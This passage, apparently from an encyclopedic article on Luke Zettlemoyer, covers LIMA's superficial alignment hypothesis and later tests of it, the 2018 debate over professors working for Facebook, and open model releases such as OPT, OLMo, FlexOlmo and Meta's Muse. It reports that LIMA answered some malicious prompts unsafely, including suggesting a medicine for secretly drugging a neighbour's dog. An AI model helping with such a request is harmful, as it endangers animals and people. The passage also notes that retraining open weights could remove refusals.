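LIMA also usually did better than the fifth rival, a copy of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. That was striking for so little data, but the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The test prompts also weren't fully independent of the training prompts. Two groups of the paper's authors wrote most of the test prompts and some of the training prompts, and they report "significant contact" between the groups.

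Two further experiments supported the hypothesis. Training a smaller model on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are unlikely to have taught the model much about the world, so they probably brought out an ability it already had.

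### Alignment as format and alignment as safety

In the LIMA paper, "alignment" means getting a text predictor to answer as a helpful assistant would. In AI safety, the word usually means making sure a system behaves safely or that its goals can be trusted. LIMA was not designed to test that. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed secretly drugging a neighbour's dog, LIMA suggested a medicine.

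A model can even behave less safely after learning the assistant's format. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on LIMA's data. It scored 0.86 for toxicity and 4.63 for harmful answers, compared with 0.77 and 3.84 for the untuned model. Meta's own chat version had perfect scores of 0 and 1. These tests measure what a model writes, so even perfect scores are little evidence about its goals.

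### Later tests of the hypothesis

Human preference was a poor guide to whether a model could do a task. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of a Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as training continued.

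Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part directly. They changed only the base model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of next token, training it to imitate the chat version. This gave all of the chat version's improvement on toxicity and harm, but on average only 58% of its improvement in maths and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, the altered model set out every step like the chat version but made an arithmetic error, adding $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

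The last layer is only one possible boundary between style and ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, say "adapted" instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety, and measure how much information the adaptation takes. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

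The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's weights. On this definition, the hypothesis holds if many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a recent version of AI2's OLMo, was pretrained on terabytes of text. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a long paragraph, raised its score on school maths from below 30% to 72.2%.

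This is strong evidence that a little information can bring out a lot of ability, but it does not show that tuning adds only style. With SmolLM3, a smaller model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues scored at most 58.4% starting from the pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the fully tuned version. Part of that gap may come from practice, because the full tuning included training problems from the same maths collection.

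Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because it can reward a model for correct answers it was never shown. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts, which suggests that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's answers did add new reasoning patterns.

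Recent support comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, whose co-authors include Zettlemoyer's former student Sewon Min. They made the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model begin each answer with two fixed tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay". Its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, with no change to its weights. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

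Wang and colleagues also traced part of the effect to synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning that Olmo 3 was trained on late in pretraining. Of these examples, 83% began with "Okay". When the researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy, up from 2%. But starting with "Okay" had already helped before this stage. Developers now include worked reasoning in pretraining, so "learned in pretraining" covers more than it did for LIMA's model in 2023.

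Some researchers still defend a strong form of the hypothesis. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), no amount of later training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not provide. The gains from training on a stronger model's answers seem to contradict this. A narrower limit is more plausible for reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any such method may need exponentially many checks of its answers to improve much on the base model.

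The surviving part of LIMA's hypothesis is that pretraining supplies much of a model's ability and a small amount of tuning can make it usable. How much more training can add seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes three cases. If the base model sometimes solves a problem, reinforcement learning can make success more frequent. If it has the component skills but can't combine them, it needs help combining them. If it lacks the skills, it has to acquire them first. Qu has studied this scheme only on artificial tasks with three small models.

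## Working for a university and a company, and releasing models openly

Zettlemoyer worked on RoBERTa, BART and LIMA while he held posts at both the University of Washington and Facebook (later Meta), an arrangement called dual affiliation. In 2018 his move to Facebook became part of a public argument about whether companies were taking too many of the people who train new researchers.

### From Google's offer to Facebook's

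In 2017 Zettlemoyer turned down a job at a Google laboratory in Seattle. He said it would have paid more than three times his university salary, which was about $180,000 according to public records. Gulf News' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he took a post at AI2 instead because it let him keep teaching. He said many professors split their time this way, and that with industry salaries so much higher, "people only do this because they really care about being an academician."

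AI2 is a nonprofit, so he didn't have a company affiliation until he started at Facebook in March 2018. The two decisions are compatible, since Facebook also let him keep his professorship, but Facebook probably left him less time for it than AI2 had. Academics at Facebook typically spent 80% of their time at the company, according to Seattle24x7's *Seattle A.I. Talent and Mentors Becoming American Idols*, while AI2 let Noah Smith and Yejin Choi spend half of theirs at the university. Neither figure is specific to Zettlemoyer.

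Facebook said in a July 2018 post that Zettlemoyer had joined its Seattle office. Some trade reports had him leading the laboratory there, but the post does not support this, although it named Jessica Hodgins as head of the new Pittsburgh laboratory and Jitendra Malik as the leader of FAIR in Menlo Park. GeekWire called Zettlemoyer a "key hire" and had earlier quoted a spokesman who said Zettlemoyer would report to Menlo Park.

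### The argument over dual affiliation

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, was the main defender of dual affiliation. He spent 80% of his time at the company. He compared the arrangement to medicine and law, where professors often practise as well as teach.

LeCun argued that professors with two jobs would still teach and advise, so universities would lose little. He told GeekWire that Facebook hired only one or two people from each university and needed the universities' students as future employees. "That would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline," he said in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (Vanian, 2018).

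Oren Etzioni, who ran AI2, thought an 80% job at Facebook would leave professors no time for their duties to students. He accused the company of pursuing a department's entire NLP faculty and asked, in comments to GeekWire, whether Facebook's motto was now "Move fast, and break academia". Etzioni had a stake because Facebook had just hired Zettlemoyer from his institute. But Dan Weld, a Washington professor and collaborator of Zettlemoyer's, also said that companies were "eating the seed corn".

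LeCun's limit of one or two hires would protect a department only if Facebook were the only company recruiting. In 2017, six of Washington's 20 AI professors were on full or partial leave to work for companies. Ed Lazowska, another computer science professor there, called the problem a tragedy of the commons in Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Each company can hire a few professors without doing much harm, but together they can use up the supply of teachers.

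LeCun's second argument was that students would get access to more computing power and a wider group of researchers. Facebook also promised to support some doctoral students and give millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so professors could spend less time raising money. But the Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two colleagues argued in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that dual affiliation harmed students and held back research. Lazowska had a narrower concern that a university could become too close to one company, because he thought every company should have an equal chance to hire its students.

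LeCun also argued that FAIR's work would remain open. He said its researchers could choose their own topics and publish regularly, and that Facebook did not use its patents to stop others from using its inventions. Malik told Axios that researchers could even publish results that reflected badly on their employer. Etzioni answered that a company laboratory is still "accountable to the corporation". Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon said an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether sad posts keep people using its product. The freedom to publish doesn't fully answer this objection, since a company can influence which questions its researchers ask.

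Etzioni suggested that professors split their time equally instead of 80–20. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for more university research through professorships, fellowships and grants. Universities would then not lose teaching time, but companies would get less of the professors' work in return.

### Teaching and advising since 2018

Zettlemoyer kept teaching and advising. His University of Washington homepage lists him as teaching the introductory AI course in autumn 2022, winter 2024 and autumn 2024, among other terms, and he says there that he admits new students every year. The page also lists 21 doctoral graduates, seven who finished between 2012 and 2018 and 14 who finished between 2019 and 2025. Six of those 14 went straight to assistant professorships.

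These numbers are evidence against the worst fears of 2018, at least in his case, but weaker evidence that the second job didn't harm his students. A new professor starts with few students, so his number of graduates would probably have risen anyway, and six of the 14 had a second adviser. The list also doesn't show how much time he gave each student, or measure the combined effect of many companies hiring at once, which was Lazowska's point.

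### Three degrees of openness

LeCun's defence of FAIR depended on open research, but "open" can mean several things. In the most limited form, researchers publish a paper describing a system and its results. Open weights means releasing a model's trained parameters, with or without its data and training code, so that others can run the model, examine it and train it further. A fully open model also includes its training data, code and training records, so that others can study how it was made.

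OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but did not release its weights, so outsiders could pay to use the model but couldn't inspect its parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a set of models built at Meta to match GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters. *OLMo* (2024) described a fully open model from AI2. Zettlemoyer co-authored both papers.

| | OPT-175B | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
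| Weights | For approved researchers, on request | For anyone, with copies saved during training |
| Training data | Described in the paper | Released in full, as Dolma |
| Code | Released | Released, including the code that built the dataset |
| Training records | Logbook | Logs |
| Licence | Non-commercial | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |

The weights of OPT-175B were not fully open, because people had to apply for them. Applications were open to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta released the smaller OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters, without this requirement. But Zhang and colleagues also published a logbook of the problems they met in training, which developers who release only weights usually keep private. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and took more than 100 machines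 out of use. When training became unstable, the team often went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

Zhang and colleagues wanted more people to study large models, including their biases and other harms. They argued that the whole research community should define those harms and needed access to the models to do so. Another reason for sharing was the resources needed for training. OPT-175B took 992 high-end processors to train, and although its carbon footprint was about a seventh of GPT-3's, the researchers warned that repeated attempts to build such models would increase total emissions.

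Zhang and colleagues also reported that OPT-175B scored higher than GPT-3 (69.5 against 67.2) on a test of bias towards stereotyped sentences. They thought the cause was probably the training data, which included a large collection of unmoderated Reddit discussions. The same data may have helped the model recognise hate speech, which it did better than GPT-3. The two models were close in general ability, with OPT-175B roughly matching GPT-3 on ten of 16 language tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

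The case for *OLMo* was more about science. If researchers have the training data, they can check whether a model learned an answer or copied it, and versions of the model saved during training let them see when an ability appeared. *OLMo* accepted that people could use the model to cause harm, but argued that openness would also speed up research on those harms. It also argued that a stricter licence would do little to reduce the overall risk when similar models were already available under permissive ones. That argument is reasonable for a model no more capable than its rivals, but it would not justify releasing one that was well ahead of them.

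### FlexOlmo and the single central model

Even a fully open model requires its developers to gather all the training data in one place. A newspaper or hospital might be willing to contribute to a model but not to hand over its archives. *FlexOlmo* (2025), another paper Zettlemoyer co-authored, presents a way for such organisations to contribute while keeping their data.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which several modules can process each token and a router decides how much each contributes. In simplified form, the output for a token with internal vector x is:

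y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and gᵢ(x) is its share of the total. The shares add up to 1. The router sets them by comparing x with a vector that represents each module's data.

Developers usually train all the modules together. In FlexOlmo, everyone starts with the same module trained on public text. Each data owner then separately trains a new module on its own computers, alongside a frozen copy of the public one. The developers can combine the owners' modules afterwards without more training because each was trained to work with the same public module. Each owner shares the new module's parameters but keeps the documents.

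An owner can also withdraw. Suppose that for some token the public module has a share of 0.5, a news module 0.3 and a code module 0.2. If the newspaper leaves, the developers delete its module and the router divides its share between the other two in proportion to their own shares, giving about 0.71 to the public module and 0.29 to the code module. An ordinary model has no separate part to remove, so the developers might have to retrain it without the newspaper's articles.

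The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained modules improved the public model's average score by 41% in relative terms. FlexOlmo also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. The second result matters more, because the first could come simply from having more data. But the researchers assembled the seven "private" datasets themselves as stand-ins, so the test did not involve real owners with legal and commercial demands. A module can also memorise some of its training text, so withholding the documents themselves doesn't guarantee their privacy.

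Zettlemoyer's AI2050 project has a similar aim. Schmidt Sciences describes it as a challenge to the idea that one centrally trained model will always perform best. The project proposes to break up that model to improve performance, open up development and use data more responsibly. FlexOlmo is evidence that this can work on a modest scale. It is still partly centralised, since every data owner builds on the same public model and someone has to combine the modules.

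### What openness makes possible, and what it risks

The strongest evidence for the value of fully open models is the research that depends on them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the next version of OLMo, points to studies of how training proceeds, how models acquire concepts and what they memorise. In the 2026 experiment with "Okay", researchers could trace a model's reasoning to synthetic examples in its training data because AI2 had released Olmo 3's data as well as its weights.

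The main objection to open release is that it is permanent. A company that offers a model through its own website can block a user or correct a fault for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, and anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, possibly removing its safeguards. LIMA gives some reason for concern, because if 1,000 examples can turn a text predictor into an assistant, a small amount of training might also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Withdrawal from FlexOlmo is limited in the same way, since an owner can leave the official version but not the copies that other people already hold.

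Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights raise concerns of their own. Meta gave the model extra safety training for that reason and said it met the release thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. This may stop casual misuse, but it protects less against someone willing to retrain the model.

People disagree about how much harm open models have done. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at AI2, wrote in 2024 that many of the predicted risks, including disinformation and phishing, had been disproved. A reader of his essay, Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, replied that the paper he cited had found only too little evidence to prove the risks. The reader seems right, since a lack of evidence for harm is not proof of safety, especially as models improve. The same reader still supported OLMo,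 arguing that its data and records would help researchers a great deal and that it would add little for criminals, who could already use Meta's Llama.

That defence depends on how capable the model is compared with others. The most capable models also raise the question of who should decide whether to release them. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, the governance researcher Elizabeth Seger pointed out that "democratising" AI can mean letting more people build it or letting more people help govern it. The two can conflict, because the public, if given a say, might decide that some models are too dangerous to release.

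### Meta's changing policy

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which *Introducing Muse Spark* describes as the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, but kept its weights private. Safety was a likely reason, and so was revenue. Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Meta wanted models it could keep proprietary and charge people to use. Lambert had warned in 2024 that Meta could stop releasing models at any time.

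Meta partly returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. It was the company's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies or governments. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Many developers can use it for free under a licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

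Both are open-weight models, though news reports and Zuckerberg often call them "open source". Griffin and Wagner note that Muse Glimmer's users don't get everything that went into making it. Meta trained it on data generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models, so outsiders would struggle to reproduce it. As of late 2026, Meta releases the weights of some models, on terms that vary from model to model, and keeps other models private. OLMo is considerably more open than either release.

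### Zettlemoyer's stated views

Zettlemoyer's views on openness are harder to establish than his work on open models. He discussed the significance of open source and open science on a podcast in October 2023, but the episode description, TWIML AI's *Scaling Multi-Modal Generative AI with Luke Zettlemoyer* (2023), lists the subject without giving his position. The AI2050 proposal supports opening up the development of language models and using data responsibly, but it does not address whether developers should release the weights of a dangerous model.

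His co-authored papers are weak evidence of his opinions on AI risk or regulation. OPT had 19 authors, and a researcher can contribute to a model without agreeing with every argument for its release. Meta's policy is even weaker evidence, because Zuckerberg has set it out in his own name and the company has changed it twice since 2025.
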